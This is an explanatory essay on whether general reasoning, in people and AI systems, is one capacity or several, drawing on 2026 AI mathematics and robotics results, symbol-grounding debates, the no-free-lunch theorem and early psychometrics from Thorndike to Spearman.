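# Is general reasoning one capacity or several? Language, mathematics, the physical world and other people

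## The question and the terms needed to follow it

General reasoning is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems across many subjects. Psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether this ability comes from a single capacity in people or from several, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now ask the same question about machines. On the one-capacity view, the same capacity enables a person or a machine to reason well about mathematics, language, the physical world and other people. On the several-kinds view, these subjects require distinct competences, and a person or a machine can have some without the others. The answer bears on whether there will be a single point at which a machine becomes an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks.

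Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, holds an extreme version of the several-kinds view. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, she says: "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural." She argues that different problems need different abilities, and that some abilities interfere with each other. Young children, for example, learn fast and flexibly but are poor at long-term planning. Companies are investing a good deal of money in something closer to the opposite view. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Jeremy Avigad, who directs an institute for computer-aided mathematics at Carnegie Mellon University, explains corporate interest in mathematical AI partly by a belief that combining machine learning with mathematical precision is the key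 to general intelligence. The investment would return the most if skill in mathematics carried over to everything else.

### Proving theorems and clearing kitchens

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a language model, an AI system that engineers first train to predict text and then usually train further on tasks and people's feedback. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that an internal version of Astra solved ten open problems, in fields from high-dimensional geometry to lattice cryptography. The computation used to find all ten solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at the rates OpenAI charges for Sol, another of its models. Astra then translated each argument into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. OpenAI was reporting on its own product, but outsiders can use the Lean files to check part of the claim.

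The same model is much less consistent at handling objects. RoboDojo is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing systems. Its simulated part has 42 robot tasks. According to Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*, Astra briefly had the highest average score of any model, ahead of models built specially for robots. It did very well on tasks that need some knowledge and little dexterity, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, and badly on tasks that need precise movement. The best specialised robot models had the reverse pattern. A couple more precision tasks might have put another model first, so the average is a poor guide to how well Astra can handle simulated objects.

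Real kitchens are harder still. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey for the research organisation Epoch AI, splits cleaning up after a meal into three jobs: running the dishwasher, cleaning and storing items, and wiping the cooking surfaces. As of February 2026, no robot could do all three. A humanoid from the company Figure loaded plates and glasses but no small cutlery, and Figure had not shown it working in a new kitchen. Robot arms from another company, Physical Intelligence, wiped counters and put things away, sometimes in homes that were not in their training data. Nobody had tested a robot with a dishwasher that was already nearly full.

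The gap is narrowing. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* reports Figure's more recent claim that its robots completed 56 percent of whole tasks across 30 homes they had never entered. But those tasks were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, and no outside group has reviewed the figures. *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, October 2026) described a San Francisco company that was betting on humanoids for a home cleaning service. The contrast between proving theorems and doing housework therefore describes the situation in 2026 and may not last.

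A robot's performance is easy to misread as a measure of its reasoning, because a robot that drops a fork may have reasoned well but had a bad gripper. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tried to separate the two by testing only the language model that makes a household robot's high-level decisions, leaving out the model that controls its fine movements. The best language models scored 40 percent, while people averaged 95 percent. The models did worst at planning several steps through space and at understanding the people around them, which suggests that poor motor control is not the only reason robots fail. However, those models date from 2025, and a later report points the other way. Astra's makers did not design it for the physical world, yet with a robotic arm and a video feed it can teach itself to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, according to Hindustan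 Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*.

### Four kinds of generality

Sorting such evidence requires names for the kinds of generality a system may have. The table lists four, each with an invented example.

| Kind | The ability to handle unfamiliar problems about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Linguistic generality | Language | Working out what an ambiguous clause in a lease commits the tenant to |
| Mathematical generality | Mathematics | Proving a statement in a branch new to the solver |
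| Physical generality | Objects and actions | Clearing a stranger's kitchen without breaking anything |
| Social generality | Other people | Seeing why a colleague has gone quiet, and what would help |

These definitions depend heavily on the word "unfamiliar". In WFTV's *Home robots still struggle with real-world navigation and tasks*, Alper Canberk, a robotics researcher at the company Sunday Robotics, says the test is whether a model has learned structure that transfers to a new home or is "simply exploiting familiarity". The AI researcher François Chollet made a parallel argument about benchmarks in 2019. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises his argument that a high score measures skill, which a developer can achieve with enough training data without producing any general reasoning. The range of problems also matters, so a program that only corrects French grammar lacks linguistic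 generality, even if its corrections are flawless.

The division into four kinds of reasoning is provisional, and the kinds overlap. A carpenter fitting a staircase applies geometry, a branch of mathematics, to a physical object. Negotiation requires both language and an understanding of what the other side wants. Science draws on all four, since a chemist has to calculate, handle glassware, read the literature and persuade a sceptical referee.

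The developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke divided human cognition differently. She proposed that it starts from a few evolutionarily old systems, each specialised for one domain. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) summarises the main domains in her work as objects, numbers, actions and space, with social interaction as a possible fifth. Like the table, her list separates numbers from things and perhaps from people, but it does not include language. The same paper notes how closely argument, science and mathematics have depended on language for thousands of years. The Greek word *logos* could mean speech, account or argument.

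Recent mathematics still gives some reason to treat language and mathematics as separate. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Mathematicians told NPR that they thought the 166-page proof was correct but found it very hard to learn from (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). Finding a proof and explaining it to a reader look like different achievements here. The case is weak evidence, though, because OpenAI might have got a readable proof if it had trained its model to write one.

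### Thorndike's division of 1920

The American psychologist Edward L. Thorndike proposed a similar scheme for a general audience in *Intelligence and Its Uses* (1920), which distinguished three intelligences. Mechanical intelligence is the ability to understand and manage things, such as a knife, a boat or a river. Social intelligence is the ability to understand and manage people. Abstract intelligence deals with ideas and symbols, and Thorndike grouped words, numbers, chemical formulae and legal decisions under it.

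Thorndike sorted cases by whether the mind is dealing directly with the things and people in front of it. He counted the study of general facts about them, as in physics or sociology, as abstract work. A plumber and a physicist may both understand how water behaves, but in his scheme they use different intelligences to do so. The four kinds of generality differ from Thorndike's scheme mainly by separating words from numbers, which leaves open whether a system that masters one thereby masters the other.

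Thorndike held that people are fairly consistent within each intelligence and uneven between them. Someone who learns carpentry quickly could usually have become nearly as good a mason or plumber, while the best mechanic in a factory may fail as a foreman. But he also reported a rough overall correlation between the intelligences. A person who is notably intelligent in one respect is usually above average in others, so both sides of the present dispute can find support in the same few pages.

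He also noticed that some kinds of intelligence were harder to test than others. Psychologists had good tests of abstract intelligence, and the US Army had given such tests to nearly two million recruits. Tests of mechanical intelligence were being developed, with tasks that ranged from putting a nut on its bolt to reassembling an intricate lock. Social intelligence was hard to test in a laboratory, because a real test needs live people to respond to and time to adapt to them. A century later, researchers still find some kinds of reasoning much easier to score than others, and more evidence accumulates about the kinds that are easy to score.

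### Three things "one capacity" can mean

Thorndike's rough correlation is a fact about scores, and several different causes could produce it. People who speak of "one capacity" may have any of three claims in mind:

- *Correlation*: scores in the different domains rise and fall together from one person or system to the next.
- *Shared machinery*: the same parts of a brain or a model do the work in each domain.
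- *Transfer*: learning in one domain supplies competence in another.

An invented example shows how each can hold without the others. Suppose ten firms each build a robot clerk that keeps accounts and settles customers' quarrels, using a separate program for each job. Rich firms buy good versions of both programs and poor firms buy bad ones, so skill at accounts and skill at quarrels go together across the ten clerks. The two skills are only correlated, because an engineer could delete the accounts program without harming the other one, and extra practice at accounts would not make a clerk better at settling quarrels.

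In another version of the example, all ten clerks have the same reasoning engine, which applies whatever rulebook it receives. Each firm writes one rulebook for accounts and another for quarrels, and the quality of one is unrelated to the quality of the other. A fault in the engine would spoil both jobs, because both use it. But since the engines are identical, only the rulebooks create differences between clerks, so scores on accounts do not correlate with scores on quarrels. A better accounts rulebook also would not improve how a clerk handles quarrels.

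Transfer can occur alone when the clerk again has separate programs for accounts and quarrels. Each firm trains its accounts program on the same standard ledgers, then uses that program's worked examples of fair division to train the quarrels program. Learning about accounts has therefore made the clerk better at quarrels. After this training, an engineer can delete the accounts program without affecting the quarrels program. Scores on the two tasks do not correlate across clerks, because every clerk gained equally from the ledgers and the remaining differences come from later, unrelated adjustments to each program.

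The three claims therefore need different kinds of evidence, and a strong result about one does not settle the other two. Test scores, whether from people or AI systems, provide evidence about correlation. Psychologists use the term general factor, or *g*, for the statistical factor that accounts for the largest shared part of the differences in scores. Brain scans, the effects of brain injuries and inspections of a model's internal parts provide evidence about shared machinery. Training a system in one domain and testing it in another provides evidence about transfer.

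### Learning from answers that a program can check

Transfer matters especially for AI because developers can train systems far more cheaply in some domains than in others. In reinforcement learning, a system makes many attempts at a task, receives a reward for the good ones, and is adjusted to make similar attempts more likely. The reward is verifiable when it comes from an automatic check of the answer, such as a proof checker like Lean or a set of tests that a program has to pass.

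Without such a check, people have to do the grading. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying in June 2025 that nobody could hire enough people to grade Olympiad proofs for this sort of training. The next month OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had scored 35 of 42 points on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI described it as a general-purpose reasoning model not trained specifically for the contest. According to an OpenAI researcher, the same reinforcement learning system had also helped train a model that came second in a programming contest and another that carries out tasks for users. This shows that one training method worked in several areas, but not that there was transfer between them, since each model may have had its own practice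 problems.

Automatic checks have limits even in mathematics. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that a team under Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof OpenAI released for Navier–Stokes does not match the argument in the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code reflects a solution, but the automatic check covered only the code, not the paper. There is no comparably rigorous way to check reasoning about an apology or a half-cleared table. This is one reason arguments about AI so often return to grounding, which is whatever connects a system's internal states to the things they are about and reveals the system's errors.

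### Why forecasters care

AGI has no agreed definition. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky expected that machines would soon read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, tasks that involve language, objects and people. The term spread in the late 1990s and early 2000s among researchers who thought their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions later dropped the physical world, once it was obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria for AI systems, describes one scheme in which physical abilities add to a system's generality but aren't required, so a machine could meet such a definition without being able to do physical tasks.

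If one capacity underlies all four domains, and improving it improves performance in each, a forecaster can look for a single date for AGI and treat progress in proving theorems as evidence of progress towards doing housework. If each domain needs a distinct competence, these may develop at different rates, and the date of AGI depends on which of them the definition includes and which of those comes last.

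Some current forecasts assume that the reasoning of existing AI will carry over to physical tasks. Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the robotics laboratory Pantograph, expects that in less than two years a robot will be able to assemble copies of itself. He argues in the Hindustan Times article on humanoids that once robots can reliably perform single dexterous acts, existing AI will supply the intelligence to chain them into complex tasks. Canberk's experience gives some reason to doubt this. He told WFTV that many robot models work well over short periods but have too little effective memory for a job that runs from the dining table to the dishwasher.

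Separate competences could still improve together. If firms spend heavily on mathematics, robots and conversation at the same time, all three may improve without any transfer between them. A forecaster who expected them to keep improving together would be wrong once firms shifted their spending to one domain.

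## Arguments from grounding, computation and specialization

Two arguments support the view that general reasoning is several capacities. The grounding argument is that reasoners discover their mistakes in a different way in each subject, so practice in one subject leaves errors about another undetected. The specialization argument is that a system with limited resources can become very good at some problems only by neglecting others. Defenders of the one-capacity view answer that language already contains knowledge of every subject, or that brains and computers can in principle learn anything.

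### The grounding argument in four steps

The grounding argument combines claims from several literatures, and not every writer who makes one of the claims would accept the rest.

1. To reason well about a subject, a system needs internal states that connect to that subject, and some way to detect its own errors about it.
2. The connection differs from subject to subject. Other speakers' usage corrects mistakes about language, and proof and calculation correct mistakes in mathematics. Perception and action correct mistakes about objects, and dealings with people correct mistakes about people.
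3. One of these connections does not supply another.
4. Breadth in one domain therefore does not bring breadth in the others.

The third premise, the empirical one, is false if read strictly, because someone who has never cooked can learn from a book that hot oil catches fire. The version worth defending is that one connection supplies too little information about another subject for a system to handle unfamiliar problems there. How much is too little may change as developers train systems on more data.

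Yann LeCun, a leading researcher on neural networks, holds something close to this third premise. In The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he says that people who expect AGI soon greatly underestimate how complicated the real world is, and that turning it into tokens, the word-sized pieces of text that language models process, will not work. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, reaches a conclusion much like the fourth step. Bakshi, a lawyer in New Delhi, argues that progress on one requirement of general intelligence does not by itself count as progress on the others. But his requirements concern computation, evolution, institutions and economic incentives, so even if he is right, it would not follow that mathematics and housework need separate competences.

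### Harnad's dictionary

The first premise comes mostly from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. In 1990 many researchers thought of the mind as a symbol system, which manipulates tokens according to explicit rules. People can interpret the tokens as words or numbers, but the rules depend only on the tokens' shapes. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad asked how such tokens could mean anything to the system itself.

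Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Looking up a word leads only to more words. A person who already speaks another language might manage it, as cryptologists do with ancient scripts, because they can draw on their first language and their experience of the world. Harnad thought the task was impossible for someone learning Chinese as a first language, and that a purely symbolic machine was in the same position.

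Harnad's proposed solution to the symbol grounding problem has three layers. The lowest consists of internal copies of what reaches the senses, such as the shapes a horse casts on the retina, which let a person tell one horse from another. The next layer keeps only the features that separate horses from donkeys and other things a person might confuse with them. Each category gets its name at this layer. The top layer combines names into descriptions, which can teach a person new categories. Someone who has grounded "horse" and "stripes" can learn that a zebra is a striped horse, and then recognise one on first seeing it.

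In *Language Writ Large* (2024), a dialogue with the language model GPT-4, Harnad distinguishes direct grounding, through the senses and movement, from indirect grounding, through words. On his view, a word can be grounded through other words, without its own experience, provided that some words are grounded directly. This only partly supports the third premise. It leaves open how much direct grounding a system needs before descriptions can supply the rest, and whether that grounding has to be the system's own or could belong to the people who wrote its training text.

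### Five kinds of grounding

Harnad was writing about symbolic programs, and he hoped that neural networks would learn the sensory categories. Language models are neural networks, but text-only models have no senses from which to learn those categories. They turn each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and adjust those numbers to predict text better. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask whether such vectors can be about anything beyond language. They found that researchers were using "grounding" with five meanings, which the table illustrates with the word "dog".

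| Kind of grounding | What it connects "dog" to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Actual dogs |
| Sensorimotor | Stored sights, sounds and movements, such as an image of a dog |
| Relational | Other words or concepts, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | The meaning that two speakers have settled on in conversation |
| Epistemic | Facts about dogs in a store of knowledge, such as a database |

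They argue that only referential grounding solves Harnad's problem. The other four connect one representation to another, which raises the same question. Connecting the word "dog" to a mental image of a dog, for instance, does not explain what makes the image about dogs. This counts against Harnad's own solution, since its lower layers consist of sensory representations.

On their account, referential grounding has two conditions. The system's internal state must carry information about something in the world, and evolution, learning or training must have selected the state because it carries that information. The second condition makes error possible. Smoke carries information about fire, but it wasn't selected to do so, and so it can't misrepresent fire. Certain neurons in the visual system evolved to respond to edges, so if one fires when no edge is there, it misrepresents the scene.

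Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some language models meet both conditions. Text carries information about the world because people who live in the world wrote it. Most people have never been near enriched uranium but can talk about it because they have learned from others, and a language model learns from others in the same way, through the text they wrote. For the second condition, they point to training on human feedback, in which people rank a model's answers partly by whether they are true. This training preserves internal states that help the model give true answers, and whether an answer is true depends on the world.

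Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue that a body and senses are neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. Suppose that implants record everything that millions of people see, hear and do over their lives, and that engineers train a network to predict the recordings. The network would have rich links between words and sensations, but it would still be learning from records of other people's contact with the world, as a language model does. In a later blog post on the paper, they add that attaching a language model to a robot does not by itself give the model any new ability to refer to things. They see more promise in recent robot models from Google and Physical Intelligence, because training these models preserves internal states that help the robot act successfully.

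Neither argument has settled the matter. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but maintains that the grounding problem remains unsolved. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what referential grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding, and Coelho Mollo and Millière decline to claim that language models understand anything. Referential grounding may not be evidence of competence either, since a model may refer to forks without knowing how to pick one up from a crowded sink.

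Coelho Mollo and Millière make one exception that bears on the second premise. The meaning of a logical word such as "and" or "or" seems to consist entirely of its relations to other expressions, so a model that learns those relations from text may capture the word's full meaning. If much of mathematics works the same way, a system could ground mathematics, unlike cookery, without any contact with objects. But they make the point only about logical words and conjunctions, and extending it to mathematics would require further argument.

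### Meaning and correction

The first premise requires both a connection to the subject and a way to detect errors, and a system can have one without much of the other. A thought experiment by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller helps separate them. Two castaways on neighbouring islands send each other messages by undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, and eventually cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself. Bender and Koller concluded that the octopus's messages would lack meaning. They also predicted that it would fail when asked how to build a coconut catapult, because it had never encountered a coconut.

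Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that present language models often answer such questions plausibly. On their view, the octopus's word "coconut" might even refer to coconuts, if its learning had the right history. But although its messages may have meaning, the octopus gets very little correction about catapults. If a castaway follows its instructions and the catapult collapses, the octopus learns only what the castaway notices and tells it.

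A system's errors can also be corrected without settling what its symbols mean. A proof checker such as Lean rejects a faulty step whether or not it understands the symbols. Each game a chess program plays against itself ends in a win, a loss or a draw, and its designers can use that result to correct the program without a theory of reference.

Human feedback during training lies between the two. A person ranking answers at a desk can check a date or notice a contradiction, but can usually tell only whether instructions for unjamming a dishwasher sound right. Training therefore rewards instructions that sound right. Better ratings would help, and so would asking people to try the instructions, but then the correction would come from a physical test rather than from the rater's judgment.

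For the argument that reasoning is several capacities, how a model's errors are corrected matters more than whether its words have meaning. Even if a philosopher proved that a language model's word "dishwasher" refers to dishwashers, a forecaster would still want to know how the model gets feedback when it loads one badly.

*Experience Grounds Language* (2020), by Yonatan Bisk and colleagues, makes a claim much like the second premise. It divides the experience available to language systems into five widening "world scopes". The first is a curated collection of text, and the second is the written internet. The third adds sights and sounds, the fourth action in a physical setting, and the fifth social interaction. Each scope supplies information that the narrower ones lack. For example, a video can show someone lifting a box, but the viewer has to lift one to feel its weight.

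However, Bisk and colleagues' claim was about language itself: they argued that a system needs the wider scopes to understand language fully. According to the several-kinds argument, a system could master language from speakers' usage and still be poor with objects. The success of text-trained models on language tasks since 2020 makes this second position more plausible. It also raises the possibility that text supplies more of the wider scopes than Bisk and colleagues expected, which would weaken the third premise.

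### Language as a common medium

In *Language and Thought* (2025), the philosopher Daniel Rothschild gives the fullest argument that language carries knowledge across domains. He treats the past decade of AI as an enormous experiment. Developers built networks to recognise faces, play Go, drive cars and predict video, and many became very good at their own task. But he argues that only the systems trained extensively on language reason well across many domains, meaning that they regularly draw sensible conclusions about such things as causes, people and numbers without simply reciting their training text.

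Rothschild uses an imaginary system to answer the obvious objection that language models work in only one domain, language. When asked why American states have different birds as mascots, this system replies that birds build nests in many states, which is perfectly grammatical but useless. Real language models usually give a relevant answer, so they must be doing more than producing good sentences.

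He attributes the advantage to how little data language needs. The sentence "your bicycle has been stolen" takes about 200 bits to store, while a 15-second video of the theft, at the quality of a low-quality video call, takes about 12 million. The video includes the colour of the thief's coat and many other details that don't affect what the owner should do next. A system that predicts video has to handle all of these details, but people leave most of them out when they write, so a system that predicts text can achieve much more with the same amount of computation.

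Rothschild also relates his view to the work of Elizabeth Spelke, who has argued that human thinking begins with separate systems and that language lets people combine what those systems represent. If she is right, people start with several competences and acquire a common medium that joins them, so both sides of the dispute would be partly right.

He describes what would refute his claim. One counterexample would be a system with no training in language that could continue videos in ways that showed a good grasp of causes, people and numbers. Another would be a system without language that learned new games as quickly as people do. His examples date from the GPT-4 period, so newer systems may already have weakened the claim. The recent robot models that Coelho Mollo and Millière mention would not count against it, because their training includes language.

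Even if Rothschild is right, language may be a poor medium for physical reasoning. Compression helps when the omitted details don't matter, but they often matter in handling objects. The bicycle sentence leaves out how the thief broke the lock, which a locksmith would want to know. People seldom write down how hard to grip a wet glass, since anyone holding one can feel it.

One of Rothschild's own examples illustrates the risk. He asked GPT-4o what would happen to an unopened toilet roll on a table with one short leg. The model answered that the roll would roll towards the lower side and might fall off. Rothschild calls this answer cogent, and it is if the roll is lying on its side. The model did not mention that a roll standing on its end would probably stay where it was. Someone who tried this with a real roll and table would notice the difference at once. A single exchange from 2024 is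 weak evidence about current models, but it shows how an untested answer can read well.

Rothschild listed careful reasoning in logic and mathematics among the weaknesses of language models, but the mathematical results of 2026 have made that judgement out of date. Those who think reasoning is one capacity can attribute the improvement to general skill with language, which grew until it included proof, while those who think it is several can attribute it to developers giving the models what mathematics specifically needs, which is a great many problems with answers that a program can check.

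David Chalmers argues in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2023) that a "pure thinker", a being with no senses, is possible. Such a being could think about mathematics, for example, or about its own existence. If he is right, a language model's lack of senses does not by itself show that it cannot think.

Chalmers's argument defeats the claim that all thought must begin in the senses, but the several-kinds view does not depend on that claim. The pure thinker's most natural subject is mathematics, the domain for which the second premise requires no perception. A being that proved theorems without ever having encountered an object would therefore fit the several-kinds view quite well. A reasoner that lacked a sense but still understood what that sense reveals would count against the view, so studies of blind people and of text-only models matter to the dispute.

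### Hassabis's appeal to universal computation

In December 2025 LeCun said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that people use the phrase for human-level intelligence, which is highly specialized and only seems general to those who have it. His example was chess, which people play badly by a computer's standards because they lack the memory and speed to explore many lines of play.

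Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, replied publicly that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, a term from the researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter for the ability to do well in every environment that a computer could simulate. Hassabis made a weaker claim about people. He conceded that any finite system has to specialize to some extent in the problems it meets, but argued that a system is general if its architecture could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

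Hassabis based this on the Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that a single machine can carry out any computation if it has the right program and unlimited memory. Hassabis wrote that human brains and today's large AI models are approximately Turing machines. If that is correct, nothing in principle prevents one architecture from eventually learning both mathematics and housework.

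Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and a colleague (2026) answer in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that people have neither kind of intelligence. They say it is far from obvious that brains are approximately Turing machines. Even if brains are, they argue, a person with limited time, memory and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems, and feels general because nobody perceives their own blind spots.

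This is a good reply to the claim that people can learn anything, but it has little bearing on how the four domains are related. Reasoning about language, mathematics, objects and other people all falls within the small range of human abilities. People's inability to echolocate does not show whether they use one capacity or four in these domains.

Hassabis's argument has a different gap. A machine that can run any program still has to get the right one. A laptop can run both accounting software and a flight simulator, but installing one does not install the other. The machine also might not be able to discover the right program from examples in a reasonable time. Hassabis includes data among his conditions, but the grounding argument is about where the data come from, and data on how wet glasses slip come from wet glasses. Universality therefore makes it plausible that one kind of learner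 could work in every domain, but it does not show that learning in one domain produces competence in another.

Hassabis made a better argument in his reply about chess, when he called it remarkable that people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Evolution could not have prepared anyone to design an airliner, so some human ability must extend well beyond the tasks that shaped it. That is hard to explain if people have only a collection of narrow skills.

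Still, aircraft designers supplemented their reasoning with wind tunnels, test flights and studies of crashes. This history is consistent with a shared ability to learn, combined with a separate source of correction for each subject. Someone who held this view could agree with Hassabis about brains and still doubt that a language model's skill in mathematics is much evidence of how well it would handle physical tasks in a kitchen.

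### What the no-free-lunch theorem shows

Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on a mathematical result, the no-free-lunch theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It concerns programs that search for the best option by trying one after another. Averaged over every possible problem, all such programs do equally well. In symbols, for any two search methods *a*₁ and *a*₂,

Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₁) = Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₂),

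where *m* is the number of options tried, *d* is the series of results, and the sum runs over every possible problem *f*. Wolpert had proved a similar result for learning from examples a year earlier, and that version is easier to see in a small case.

Suppose that three boxes each hold a red or a blue ball, so there are eight possible arrangements. A learner opens the first two boxes and has to guess the color of the ball in the third. The rule of guessing that it matches the second ball succeeds in four of the eight arrangements, and the rule of guessing that it differs succeeds in the other four. Whatever the learner has seen, two arrangements remain possible, one with a red ball in the third box and one with a blue ball. No rule can therefore beat any other if all eight arrangements count equally.

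If neighbouring balls tend to match, the first rule does better, and a learner that uses it has made a correct assumption about its world. The theorem shows that a learner can outperform others only by fitting the problems it meets. Goldfeder and colleagues infer that no system can satisfy a definition of AGI that covers every computable task. That inference is reasonable, and Hassabis concedes much the same point about finite systems.

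The theorem does not show that the four domains need separate competences. It averages over every possible problem, and almost all of those are patternless, like a long series of coin tosses. The problems people care about are a tiny, orderly fraction of the total. Mathematics, language, objects and people may share enough order for one method to do well on all of them. Its poor results on patternless problems, which nobody wants to predict, could offset that success in the average.

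The theorem also doesn't show where one subject ends and another begins. An argument that used it to separate mathematics from housework would equally separate algebra from geometry, or washing plates from washing cups. To find the boundaries between competences, researchers have to find out which problems share structure.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system spreading finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so a specialist with the same energy should beat it. But with four domains, an even split leaves a quarter for each, and anything the domains share reduces the loss. They accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share an underlying structure. It can also hurt when the tasks compete for a network's capacity, which machine-learning researchers call negative transfer. Experiments are needed to find out which of these happens between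 mathematics and social reasoning.

Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which greatly improved on earlier methods. They doubt that a system that both predicted protein shapes and folded laundry would match the best specialist at either task. They may well be right, but generality requires only competence, and a person can be a competent cook and a competent bookkeeper without being the best in town at either. Goldfeder and colleagues also allow that a combined system might match the specialists if it contained specialized parts and sent each problem to the right one. Such a system would have several competences and could still meet a broad definition of AGI, although they would prefer to replace that goal with one based on how fast a system adapts.

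### Moravec's paradox and trade-offs between abilities

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at intelligence tests and board games, but very hard to make them match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. This is called Moravec's paradox. LeCun's version is that computers could do calculus decades ago, while robots still cannot do what any cat can. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that natural selection made people extremely good at perception and movement because these mattered so much to survival, and that people wrongly assume these tasks are simple because they find them easy.

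Moravec's paradox gives forecasters a reason not to judge how hard a task is for a machine by how hard it feels to a person. It is weaker evidence for separate competences. The chess programs and calculus software behind it did one job each, so their inability to do housework does not show how well a broader reasoner would do it. Even a single capacity could be enough to prove theorems long before it was enough to do housework, if housework demanded more of it.

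Alison Gopnik challenges the idea of a single capacity more directly by claiming that abilities interfere with each other. Goldfeder and colleagues cite biological research that found a comparable trade-off in insects and plants, where a generalist organism has traits for many environments but never the ideal combination for one. If intelligence works the same way, adding more of it cannot improve every ability at once.

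But Gopnik's main example, that children learn flexibly and plan poorly, describes a trade-off between two ways of thinking rather than between subjects. Both ways are useful in every domain. Children explore words, toys and other people, and adults make plans in all of those areas. The trade-off may also constrain machines less than people, since a developer can run one copy of a model to explore and another to plan. To show a trade-off between the four domains themselves, a system would have to lose skill with people as it gained skill in mathematics, with its size and total training held constant.

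## What human test scores show

Most of the evidence from a century of human test scores consists of correlations. People who score well on one mental test tend to score well on almost any other, a finding psychologists call the positive manifold. It is much less certain that a single capacity causes this, because separate abilities can produce nearly the same pattern of scores.

### From a table of correlations to a factor

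A correlation of 1 between two tests means that a person's score on one predicts their score on the other perfectly, and a correlation of 0 means that it is no help. Suppose that a psychologist gives many people four tests, two with words and two with shapes, and gets these invented results:

| | Vocabulary | Reading | Mental rotation | Paper folding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
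| Reading | 0.7 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Mental rotation | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Paper folding | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |

Factor analysis summarises such a table with a few underlying quantities. The psychologist first rescales the four tests so that each has one unit of variance, a measure of how much people's scores differ. She then finds the combination of scores that captures as much of the four units as possible. In this table, that combination is the plain total of all four tests. It captures 2.3 units, the sum of any row (1 + 0.7 + 0.3 + 0.3). Mathematicians call this number an eigenvalue.

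Subtracting the shape scores from the word scores captures the most of what is left, 1 + 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 1.1 units. This difference separates people who are better with words from people who are better with shapes. The last two combinations are the differences between the two tests in each pair, and each captures 0.3 units. The first factor therefore accounts for 2.3 of the four units, or 57.5 percent.

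Now suppose that all four tests correlate equally, at 0.433. Each row again sums to 2.3, so the first factor again accounts for 57.5 percent of the variance, although these tests do not form groups. The two cases differ only in the remaining eigenvalues, the largest of which is now 0.57 instead of 1.1. A strong first factor therefore does not rule out separate groups of abilities.

This calculation is strictly principal component analysis, which is closely related to factor analysis but includes all the variance in the scores. Factor analysis models only the variance that the tests share. For the table above, it could use a general factor that contributes 0.3 to every correlation, plus a word factor and a shape factor that each add 0.4 within their own pair. The general factor would then account for 30 percent of the variance in each test, and the word or shape factor for 40 percent. A psychologist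 could instead use only a word factor and a shape factor that correlate with each other at 0.43. Both descriptions reproduce every number in the table, so the table cannot show which is right.

### Spearman, Thurstone and Carroll

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that children's performance in apparently unrelated school subjects was positively correlated. The correlations in his table range from 0.40, between music and the ability to tell musical pitches apart, to 0.83, between classics and French. Pitch discrimination correlated more strongly with classics (0.66) than with music. Spearman proposed that every test draws on a general ability, *g*, and on an ability unique to that test.

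His theory has a testable consequence. If *g* is all that any four tests share, then

*r*₁₂ × *r*₃₄ − *r*₁₃ × *r*₂₄ = 0,

where *r*₁₂ is the correlation between tests 1 and 2, and the same holds however one numbers the tests. The four tests that all correlate at 0.433 satisfy this equation. The two pairs do not, since 0.7 × 0.7 − 0.3 × 0.3 is 0.40. When Cyril Burt and other psychologists collected larger sets of scores, they found that real tests often failed too, because some pairs correlated much more highly than *g* alone could explain. By 1927 Spearman had reluctantly accepted that there were group factors as well.

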